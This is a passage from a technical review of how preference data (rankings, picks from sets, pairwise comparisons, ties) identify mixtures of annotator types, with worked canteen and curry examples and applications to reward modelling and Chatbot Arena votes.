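For any four fixed dishes, other distributions over rankings still fit the same choices. The analyst can use the theorem to discard them, because only one distribution of weights predicts the right choices for every combination of features.

The result therefore depends on the noise model being right. Suppose that annotators have no lasting preference between two kinds of response, but treat paraphrases as a single option. Given two paraphrases of one kind and a single response of the other, they pick the single response half the time. Under independent Gumbel noise, indifferent people would pick it only a third of the time. A mixed logit can match the higher rate, whichever kind is paraphrased, only if half the population strongly prefers the first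 kind and half strongly prefers the second. The developer would then train separate models for two groups that don't exist.

The other conditions can fail too. Users who write their own prompts, as on Chatbot Arena, probably see responses that depend on their tastes. The theorem also assumes that the features are known and that utility is a weighted sum of them, but a reward model usually has to learn its features. Chidambaram and colleagues leave open whether the theorem extends to more general reward models.

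### When full rankings don't reveal the types

Without features, an analyst can assume that the population consists of a few types, each with its own Plackett–Luce strengths for a fixed list of items. The unknowns are the strengths and the types' shares. Full rankings determine ν, but different sets of types can sometimes produce the same ν.

Two accounts of a canteen's staff show the problem:

| Account | Share of staff | Strength of hot | Strength of medium | Strength of mild |
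|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| First | 30% | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Second | 20% | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Second | 80% | 60 | 20 | 20 |

In both accounts, hot comes first in 52% of rankings, second in 29.3% and last in 18.7%, and medium and mild are equally likely to take either of the other places. Each of the six rankings therefore has the same probability in both accounts. But in the first account both types lean towards hot curry, while in the second a fifth of the staff lean against it.

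Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, show how to construct such examples and prove that they exist for k types whenever there are fewer than 2k items. Two types therefore need at least four items, and they prove that four are enough. They also point out that a well-known 2008 analysis of an Irish election fitted four voting blocs to rankings of five candidates. Ruling out a second solution in every case would take at least eight candidates for four blocs, so a different set of blocs might fit the Irish data equally well.

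Rankings can identify more types if we accept some exceptions. Fang and colleagues distinguish strict identifiability, which allows no exceptions, from generic identifiability, which allows exceptions that have zero probability of occurring when strengths and shares are picked at random. Zhao and colleagues' guarantee of generic identifiability from full rankings applies to six or more items. It covers up to two types for six items, six for eight items and 24 for ten.

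Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, extend this work to people who answer in different ways. In their opening example, four friends are choosing a restaurant. One ranks all four restaurants, one ranks only a top two, one ranks three and doesn't know the fourth, and one just picks a favourite from three. Combined with later work on pairs and triples, their results for two types are:

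| Answers collected | Are two types identified? |
|---|---|
| Pairs only, five or more items | Yes, with exceptions |
| Picks from three only, four or more items | Yes, with exceptions |
| Pairs and picks from three, four or more items | Yes, with exceptions |
| Picks from sets of two, three and four | Always |
| Each person's top two in order, plus pairs | Always |
| Each person's top three in order | Always |
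| Full rankings of four items | Always |

Choices from sets of two, three and four let a model recover how people differ. The subtraction used in the Block–Marschak polynomials converts these choices into the share of people with each top two, and those shares are enough when combined with the pairwise choices.

### Two types from pairs alone

The first row of that table was an open question until Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, proved that pairs generically identify two Bradley–Terry types. Counting suggests why this requires at least five items. With n items, two types have a total of 2(n−1) free strengths and one free share. Four items therefore give seven unknowns but only six pairs, while five give nine unknowns and ten pairs.

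Nonlinear equations can have more than one solution even when they outnumber the unknowns. Zhang and colleagues turned theirs into polynomial equations and used results from algebraic geometry to show that checking one suitable example is enough. They chose an example with five items and confirmed by computer that its only solutions were the intended one and the same one with the two types' labels swapped. They then added items one at a time, which works because each new item's two strengths follow from linear equations.

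The mix of β and −β is one of the exceptions. Reversing the sign of the weights turns a strength of t into 1/t, and Zhang and colleagues' example of failure has two equally common types with reciprocal strengths. Each item in a pair is then chosen half the time, however many items there are. Unequal shares don't help, because the 70–30 mix of opposite types gives the same pairwise answers as the 40–60 mix of one type and indifferent people, which also has two types.

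Zhang and colleagues regard such cases as exceptions that an analyst might reasonably assume away, but a population close to an exception can be nearly as hard to recover. Suppose half of the annotators have a weight of 1 on detail and half have −0.9. A response with one more unit of detail then wins 51.0% of comparisons, just as it would if everyone had a weight of 0.04. A response with two more units wins 51.1% in the divided population and 52.0% in the uniform one. An analyst would need about 13,000 answers on such a pair to reduce the standard error to half of this gap.

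The theorem also assumes that there are exactly two types. If f can have any shape, recovery no longer fails only in exceptional cases, because an analyst can always replace indifferent people with two equal groups who have opposite tastes. So the 2022 theorem doesn't contradict the warning from Chidambaram and colleagues about pairs. A developer who uses the theorem needs the number of types to be right, and pairwise answers may not be able to confirm that.

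### Linking answers from the same person

In all these results on pairs, each answer is anonymous. Zhang and colleagues stress how much this matters, because two anonymous answers may come from people of different types, whereas all the pairs in a ranking come from one person.

Even two linked pairs can resolve the β and −β example. Suppose half of the annotators have a weight of +2 on detail and half have −2. Each annotator compares a longer and a shorter response to each of two prompts, and the responses in each pair differ by one unit of detail. An annotator chooses the longer response both times or the shorter one both times with probability 0.88² + 0.12², or 79%, compared with 50% for indifferent annotators. The total number of votes for longer responses is the same in both populations, so a developer can't distinguish them without knowing which choices came from the same annotator.

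Chidambaram and colleagues also tested EM-DPO on linked pairs. They simulated 1,500 users from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, based on national polls, and gave each user 32 questions. Accuracy was higher than with one model for everyone for Britain (71.0% compared with 68.1%) and Pakistan (76.7% compared with 75.4%), but slightly lower for Indonesia and Mexico. The margins in favour of preferred answers were larger for all four countries. They also combined the separate models into a single policy designed to limit the loss of the worst-off group. That group's loss was 1.73 on their scale, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO.

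Learning one person's full list of weights takes far more answers, because the comparisons have to differ in as many independent ways as there are features, and the analyst needs to know how often the person would pick each option. Chidambaram and colleagues consider this unrealistic for reward models with very many features.

A ranking shows how a person orders several pairs of items, but only on one occasion, so one ranking per person still doesn't separate noise from lasting differences between people. A mixture of Plackett–Luce types separates them only by assuming that whatever a single Plackett–Luce distribution can't explain comes from lasting differences. For example, if everyone switched between the same two moods, the analysis would find two types of people.

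### Asking the same person again

An analyst can separate the two by asking the same person the same question more than once. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) work out what each kind of question reveals about a single pair of responses. Their model allows for people who have no answer, whether because they see a tie, can't compare the responses or would rather not say. It assumes that these people pick either response with equal probability when forced to choose.

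The analysis codes a pick of the first response as +1, a pick of the second as −1 and a non-answer as 0. It uses three quantities:

- μ is the average answer across the population.
- τ is the variance, across people, of each person's own average answer. It measures lasting disagreement.
- α is the share of non-answers.

Anonymous forced choices determine only μ, the average direction of preference. If the first response wins 70% of the time, μ is 0.4, but α could be anything from 0 to 0.6, and with no non-answers τ could be anything from 0 to 0.84. A 50–50 split leaves even more room:

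| Behind the 50–50 split | τ | α | Same person gives different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's judgment changes at random | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Half always pick the first, half the second | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Nobody has an answer | 0 | 1 | 50% |

Asking the same person the question again separates the second row from the other two. Two answers disagree with probability (1 − μ²)/2 if they come from different people, and (1 − μ² − τ)/2 if they come from the same person, because that person's lasting preference affects both. The between-person rate minus the within-person rate is therefore τ/2. For annotators with weights of ±2 and responses one unit of detail apart, the two rates are 50% and 21%, so τ is 0.58.

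An option to abstain can separate the first row from the third, which repeats can't do, because the share of people who abstain is α. With both repeats and abstentions, the analyst can determine all three quantities.

The right response to disagreement depends on its cause. Saravanan and colleagues suggest averaging out random noise, personalizing the model when disagreement is lasting, and asking for more information when many people have no answer. They simulated all three situations with the same win rates. A rule that used 512 anonymous answers per question did no better than guessing at which response was right, but it chose reliably when the data also included enough repeats and abstentions.

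With real annotators, the separation would be less accurate, because the formula assumes that only a lasting preference links a person's two answers. Someone may also remember the first answer and repeat it, or be in the same mood for both questions, and either would make the estimate of τ too large. Leaving time between the questions should reduce both problems. Estimating τ for one question with a standard error of 0.05 can also take about 400 people who answer twice, so a developer with thousands of prompts would probably have to settle for an average τ across many of them.

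### How many repeats average utility requires

One repeat is enough to measure lasting disagreement, but a developer needs more repeats to find the response with the highest average utility. In the earlier example, where 30% of people favour a by 4 units and 70% favour b by 1, b wins most comparisons although a is better on average. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study how many times each person must compare the same two options on the same task before the options can be ranked correctly by average utility.

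If p is the probability that a person picks a, that person's utility difference is log(p/(1−p)), in units of their noise. This equals the series

(p − (1−p)) + (p² − (1−p)²)/2 + (p³ − (1−p)³)/3 + …

The probability of picking a twice in a row is p², three times in a row is p³, and so on. With d answers per person, the analyst can estimate the first d terms and average them over the population. One of Aiyer and Shao's methods does this by counting wins. Someone who picks a in all five answers gets a score of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5, or 2.28, whereas the usual estimate would be infinite.

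For the 30/70 population, with unlimited people, the method gives:

| Answers per person | Estimated average advantage of a |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.03 |
| 2 | −0.05 |
| 3 | −0.04 |
| 4 | −0.02 |
| 5 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 0.13 |
| True value | 0.50 |

The estimate has the wrong sign until each person has answered five times. With ten answers per person, it is still far too small, but it puts *a* clearly ahead.

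Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeats needed grows with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap between the average utilities of any two options. Halving the gap therefore adds only a fixed number of repeats. No method can do better in the worst case, because two populations can look identical from d answers per person and still differ in which option is better on average. A more obvious method is to estimate each person's utility difference within the allowed range and average the estimates, but it can need a number of repeats that grows with 1/Δ².

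The average number of repeats can be much lower than the maximum. Another of their methods asks each person a random, usually small, number of questions and gives extra weight to the later terms of the series to make up for rarely reaching them. In one set of simulations with five options, it used an average of 1 to 2.24 answers per person, even as the gap shrank from 0.06 to 0.002.

These results assume that the analyst already knows how noisy people's choices are and that the noise level is the same for everyone. They also assume that repeated answers are independent, so an annotator who remembers an earlier choice would appear to have a stronger preference than they do. Existing data contain few repeats of any kind. Aiyer and Shao note that the January 2024 data from Chatbot Arena had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three per user, and nothing in the site's design leads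 users to judge the same two models on the same prompt twice.

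## Do people answer all three kinds of question from the same distribution?

An analyst can combine a person's repeated answers only if they come from the same distribution over rankings. Combining different forms of data also requires people to have the same preferences whether they rank the items, pick one or compare two. If the form of the question changes what people prefer, even unlimited rankings might not show which item they would pick.

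### What would count against a shared distribution

A violation of Luce's axiom isn't enough to show that people answer from different distributions, because commuters with fixed rankings can violate it when a red bus becomes available. A rise in one item's share when another is added is much stronger evidence, because it violates regularity and no single ν can explain it. The Block–Marschak conditions extend this check to larger collections of choices, and the triangle condition checks pairwise comparisons.

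People could pass all of these checks and still rank from one distribution and choose from another. To test for this, a researcher could randomly assign some people to rank the items and others to compare pairs. If ν is the same for every kind of question, the share of rankings that place a above b should equal the share of direct comparisons in which a beats b. Likewise, the share of people who rank an item first should equal the share who pick it from the full set. With 1,000 people in each group, the difference between two such shares has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so the test would usually detect a seven-point gap but often miss a three-point gap.

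### Decoys and compromises

Huber, Payne and Puto reported in 1982 that adding an option can raise the share of people who choose one of the original options. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes this attraction effect and the related compromise effect. In the attraction effect, the added option is a decoy that is clearly worse than one of the original two but not the other. Suppose a canteen sells a large curry for £8 and a soup for £5, then adds a small portion of the same curry, also for £8. Hardly anyone wants the small portion, but it may make the large one look like good value. In the compromise effect, the added option makes one of the originals look moderate, as a £12 dish might do for the £8 curry.

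In an experiment by Simonson and Tversky, all participants first saw pictures and descriptions of five microwave ovens. Groups of 60 and 61 people then chose from different selections of these ovens. According to *The generalized stochastic preference choice model* (2018), the share choosing one Panasonic model rose considerably when the selection also included a second Panasonic, which no random utility model can explain. Since everyone had already seen all five ovens, the extra one can't have told people much about what was on the market. But with groups of this size, the difference between two shares has a standard error of about nine percentage points, so one such experiment can detect only large effects.

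The same paper reports that Herne found a decoy effect in a political choice, when participants picked an economic union for an imaginary country to join. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites work on decoys in rhesus macaques and in choices between job finalists, but also research that challenges how robust and useful the attraction effect is. These findings don't justify assuming that decoys never matter or that every inferior option acts as one.

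A compromise effect can be consistent with a shared ν. Suppose curry and soup each get half the orders when they are the only dishes, and that after the £12 dish is added, curry gets 45%, soup 20% and the new dish 35%. The ratio of curry orders to soup orders has risen from 1 to 2.25, which violates Luce's axiom, but curry's own share has fallen. A distribution over rankings can produce these figures if 35% of people rank the new dish first and most of them rank soup second.

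A rise in an item's share also doesn't have to mean that anyone's order of preference has changed. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) gives an example with two people who choose somewhat at random:

| | x from {x, y} | x from {x, y, z} |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 20% | 30% |
| Second person | 70% | 80% |
| Average | 45% | 55% |

The first person favours y, then x, then z, and the second favours x, then z, then y. Averaging can't create the rise, because an average goes up only if at least one person's share does. Here both shares go up, although each person's order of preference is the same in every set, so the amount or pattern of noise must depend on the set.

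People may also not consider every option they are offered. The experiment in *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* offered every subset of five lotteries with a default that was worse than all of them, so a person might take the default to avoid the effort of evaluating the lotteries. If adding options changes which ones people consider, an option's share of choices can rise even though preferences stay the same.

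If annotators show the attraction effect, adding a visibly flawed paraphrase of a response could lead them to pick the better version more often, which is the opposite of the vote-splitting discussed earlier.

### Cycles in pairwise choices

Psychologists who study pairwise choice have mostly looked for cycles. In 1969 Amos Tversky used a test called weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that if a beats b and b beats c, each at least half the time, then a must beat c at least half the time. But a mixture of consistent rankings can fail this test, as the one in the canteen with the 65% cycle did.

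Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober therefore asked in 2011 whether any mixture of strict rankings could have produced the data. In *Transitivity of preferences* they report that answers from many studies designed to provoke cycles are compatible with such a mixture. This is good evidence that people's pairwise choices are less erratic than the earlier test suggested, but it doesn't show that people would rank the items, or choose from three, according to the same mixture.

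The 2011 test also assumes a new random draw from the mixture for each choice, as Birnbaum (2011) points out in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*. Suppose someone instead prefers a to b, b to c and c to a throughout half of their sessions, and has the opposite preferences throughout the other half. This person never has a consistent ranking, but their choices split 50–50 on every pair, so the pair probabilities look compatible with a mixture of rankings.

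An analyst could detect the problem by keeping each session's answers together. This person's three answers would form a cycle in every session. If the person drew a new ranking for each question, and both options in every pair were equally likely to win, only a quarter of sessions would contain a cycle.

### Are the lower places in a ranking less reliable?

Economists have compared rankings with choices by treating a ranking as a series of picks. Under Plackett–Luce, people's first and second picks should give the same strengths. If the second picks give strengths closer together, people may have stopped paying attention after finding their favourite. Hausman and Ruud (1987) and Ben-Akiva and co-authors (1991) fitted models to choices and rankings from the same tasks. Yan and Yoo (2014) replied that rankings can appear unreliable because the analyst's model is wrong.

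The reversed Gumbel noise from earlier shows how this can happen. Suppose hot, medium and mild curry have strengths 4, 2 and 1, and everyone sorts their own utilities without error:

| Pair | Odds in first place | Odds in second place, when the third curry is first | Odds in a direct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot over medium | 2.1:1 | 1.2:1 | 2:1 |
| Medium over mild | 2.7:1 | 1.7:1 | 2:1 |
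| Hot over mild | 5.8:1 | 2:1 | 4:1 |

All three columns come from one distribution over rankings. An analyst who assumed Plackett–Luce would wrongly conclude that people rank carelessly after first place, because of one mistake, the assumed noise. Comparing the first places with separate best-of-three picks would avoid this mistake, because if both come from the same ν, their shares should match whatever the noise is.

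Mao, Azari Soufiani and colleagues (2018), in *Capturing Variation and Uncertainty in Human Judgment*, also found Plackett–Luce too rigid. They fitted three models to 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. The best was a random utility model with normal noise, in which each item has its own average and variance. With only 20 parameters, it matched the share of people who ranked one item above another much more closely than Plackett–Luce did. Sea urchin had the largest variance, since people tend to love it or hate it, and tuna roll had the smallest.

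The variances matter for predicting choices. Suppose three items have the same average utility, but one has a standard deviation of 3 and the others have a standard deviation of 1. People split evenly between any two of them, but when all three are ranked, 43% of people put the item with the larger standard deviation first and another 43% put it last. An analyst who assumed equal variances would predict that a third of people put it first and a third put it last.

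Mao and colleagues also tested the models on two tasks with correct answers. People ranked four sliding puzzles by how many moves they were from the solution, or four pictures by their number of dots, and gave about 3,200 rankings for each task. The normal model again fitted best. Puzzles far from the solution were harder to put in order than puzzles close to it. In the hardest dot task, where the pictures differed by only three dots, people were more certain about the pictures with the fewest and most dots than about those in between.

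For both sushi and puzzles, the pair probabilities came from the rankings, so the close fit shows that one model describes rankings well. It doesn't show whether people would give the same answers when comparing two items at a time.

### Models in which preference depends on the set

One response to decoys is to let an item's utility depend on what else is on offer. *DeepHalo* (2026), a paper on a neural network for predicting choices, describes a general way to do this. The utility of item j in set S is

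uⱼ(S) = the sum of vⱼ(T) over all subsets T of the other items in S.

When T is empty, vⱼ(T) is item j's own utility. When T contains one other item, k, vⱼ(T) is the amount that k's presence adds to or takes away from j's utility, so vⱼ({k}) is positive if k is a decoy for j. With ten items, each item has 512 terms, but limiting T to at most one other item leaves ten.

*Choosing to Rank* builds rankings from models of this kind. The respondent ranks by repeated choice, as in Plackett–Luce, but their preference between two items can depend on which others remain. These models predicted unseen rankings better than Plackett–Luce for sushi, elections, car races and search results. Plackett–Luce predicted first place about as well, and most of the improvement was in later places. This could be because people's preferences depend on which items remain, or because different people have different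 preferences, so that the item someone ranks first helps predict what they will rank second.

Under set-dependent preferences, rankings and pairwise comparisons can each be consistent and still contradict each other. Suppose the large curry and soup tie when they are the only options, but when the small curry is added, 60% of people pick the large curry and 40% pick soup. If people rank by repeated choice and everyone puts the small curry last, 60% will rank the large curry above soup, compared with 50% who choose it over soup in a direct comparison. One ν fits the rankings and a different ν fits the comparisons. A developer who split the rankings into pairs would overestimate how often the large curry beats soup in a direct comparison, and no check on the rankings alone would reveal the error.

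### The same AI responses judged in different forms

Studies of AI responses have more often compared ratings with pairwise verdicts than pairwise verdicts with rankings. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had people rate individual responses from 1 to 7, and separately collected verdicts on pairs of the same responses, with "equal" as an option. They then checked whether the response with the higher rating had also won the comparison. For 500 pairs, the results were:

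| Ratings and direct comparison | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Favour the same response | 27.3% |
| Both equal | 13.3% |
| One is equal, the other favours a response | 45.0% |
| Favour opposite responses | 14.2% |

Ratings and direct comparisons agreed 40.6% of the time. Contradictions were much rarer than disagreements over whether one response was better. When annotators preferred one response in the direct comparison, its rating was higher than the other's 40% of the time, equal 40% and lower 21%.

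Some of this would happen even if the question stayed the same. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants repeated 75 comparisons in a second session and preferred the same response in 68.0% of them. They did so in 73.9% of cases where they had first called a response much better, and in 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. Ordinary inconsistency could therefore explain the contradictions that Bansal and colleagues found, though the tasks and annotators differed, so the comparison is rough. It probably doesn't explain all the extra ties, because many of them arise when a seven-point scale can't record small differences. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also found that qualified people struggled to stay consistent when judging complex, high-quality responses.

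Bansal and colleagues also trained one reward model on ratings from GPT-3.5 and another on its pairwise comparisons. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 responses from a language model. When people compared the results with a reference model's responses, the win rate was 33.9% without a reward model, 39.2% with the one trained on ratings and 45.1% with the one trained on pairs. When people rated the responses instead, the improvements were 5 points with the reward model trained on ratings and 4.3 with the one trained on pairs. The pairwise reward model thus had a clear advantage when people compared responses and none when they rated them. The 0.7-point lead for the model trained on ratings is too small to mean much with 553 prompts.

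More recent studies have collected several forms of judgment, but not in a way that tests for a shared ν:

- *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model for businesses, describes annotators who score each of two responses from 1 to 5 and then compare them. The same person gives both answers about the same responses, but having just written down the scores could influence the comparison.
- Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, assigned 360 people to six kinds of question about machine-written summaries or edited photos. These included ratings, pairwise comparisons, strict rankings and rankings with ties. They recommend rankings that also show how far apart the items are. But each person's answers determined which options appeared next, so the groups didn't judge the same items.
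- Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked the same 15 experts to rate and compare 150 Chinese paintings. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the experts' agreement with one another was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. This suggests that comparisons are more reliable, but agreement between experts doesn't show whether each expert's two kinds of answer match.

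The closest test of pairs against larger sets used language models as judges. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) collected answers to 200 prompts from eight models. Four other models then made 138,400 judgments of the answers, in pairs and in sets of three. Some sets of three contained two answers from closely related models, such as two versions of Llama, and one from an unrelated model. In others, an answer from another unrelated model of similar strength replaced one of the related answers.

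When a second related answer was present, the odds of choosing the unrelated answer over the first related one were about 10% higher (95% interval 5% to 17%). As with the red and blue buses, related answers took picks mostly from each other. But when Bakshi and colleagues compared choices within each prompt, the average increase was only about 3%, and chance could explain it. Related models tend to do well on the same prompts, so much of the effect may come from pooling different prompts, just as pooling different people can violate Luce's axiom even when each person satisfies it.

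The team also tried to predict the three-way choices with a nested logit fitted to the pairs. For three of the four judges, the settings that accounted for relatedness in pairs predicted the three-way choices worse than ignoring relatedness did. This counts against that nested logit as a model of both pairs and three-way choices. It doesn't refute a shared ν, because another distribution might fit both, and the experiment tested Luce's axiom instead of looking for shares that rise when the set grows.

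The human evidence in the same paper also mostly concerns Bradley–Terry. In 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes, results between versions of the same model were more one-sided than the models' scores implied. Llama 3 70B, for example, won 64.7% of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. Correlated utilities can explain this. If two models share most of their strengths and weaknesses, these cancel out, and a small difference in quality decides more of the votes. A single ν can include such correlations, so the result is evidence against giving each model one score, but not against a shared distribution. Bakshi and colleagues also found a clear red-bus effect for only one pair of model versions in 1,396 people's ratings of two to four answers on one screen.

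No study found so far puts all three kinds of question to the same people, or to randomly assigned groups, about the same AI responses. Developers who combine rankings, best-of-several picks and pairwise verdicts assume that people answer all three from the same distribution. That may be reasonable, but nobody appears to have tested it directly.

### Ties and forced choices

Strict rankings have no ties, but people often see no difference between two AI responses. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), annotators called the two answers equally good in 39 of 96 comparisons. On Chatbot Arena, ties made up 35% of votes between unrelated models and 44% of votes between versions of the same model. Ties also account for much of the disagreement between annotators. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two people gave exactly the same verdict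 44.0% of the time and opposite verdicts only 10.0% of the time.

Three items can be ordered in 13 ways if ties are allowed, but only six if they aren't. People who are forced to choose can't report the seven orderings that contain ties. This does no harm if they break ties at random, because someone who likes a and b equally and c least then answers like an even mixture of a≻b≻c and b≻a≻c. It does matter if they always break ties the same way, such as by choosing the response on the left. It also matters if a developer wants to distinguish indifference from disagreement, and an option to abstain is useful for that.

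When annotators can declare a tie, the developer has to decide what to do with it. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, describe two extensions of Bradley–Terry. In the Rao–Kupper model, people declare a tie when the difference they perceive is below some threshold, and

P(i wins) = vᵢ/(vᵢ + θvⱼ).

In Davidson's model, ties take votes from both sides in proportion, so the odds between the two items stay at vᵢ to vⱼ:

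P(i wins) = vᵢ/(vᵢ + vⱼ + 2θ√(vᵢvⱼ)).

In both, θ controls how common ties are. If we choose θ so that equally strong items tie half the time, an item twice as strong as its rival gets these results:

| Model | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties | Win rate with ties as half-wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper | 40.0% | 14.3% | 45.7% | 74% | 63% |
| Davidson | 34.3% | 17.2% | 48.5% | 67% | 59% |

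The Bradley–Terry figure for these strengths is 67%. Dropping ties gives the same figure under Davidson's model but exaggerates the difference under Rao–Kupper. Counting each tie as half a win, as *Command A* does, understates the difference under both. When Bakshi and colleagues dropped ties, votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley–Terry predicted, but only 1.19 times when they counted ties as half-wins. Ties also make judges harder to compare, because a judge who declares more of them pulls every win rate towards 50% (*The Format is the Filter*, 2026).

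Developers often discard close pairs before training. Chen and colleagues cite the developers of Llama 3, who left out pairs with similar responses. When Chen and colleagues added near-ties to ordinary direct preference optimization in translation and summarization experiments, the results got worse, because the method treated one response in each pair as a clear winner. Versions based on the two tie models didn't have this problem, and they kept the trained model closer to the original. However, the near-ties came from automatic scores rather than from people declaring a tie, so the experiments don't show which model better describes human indifference.
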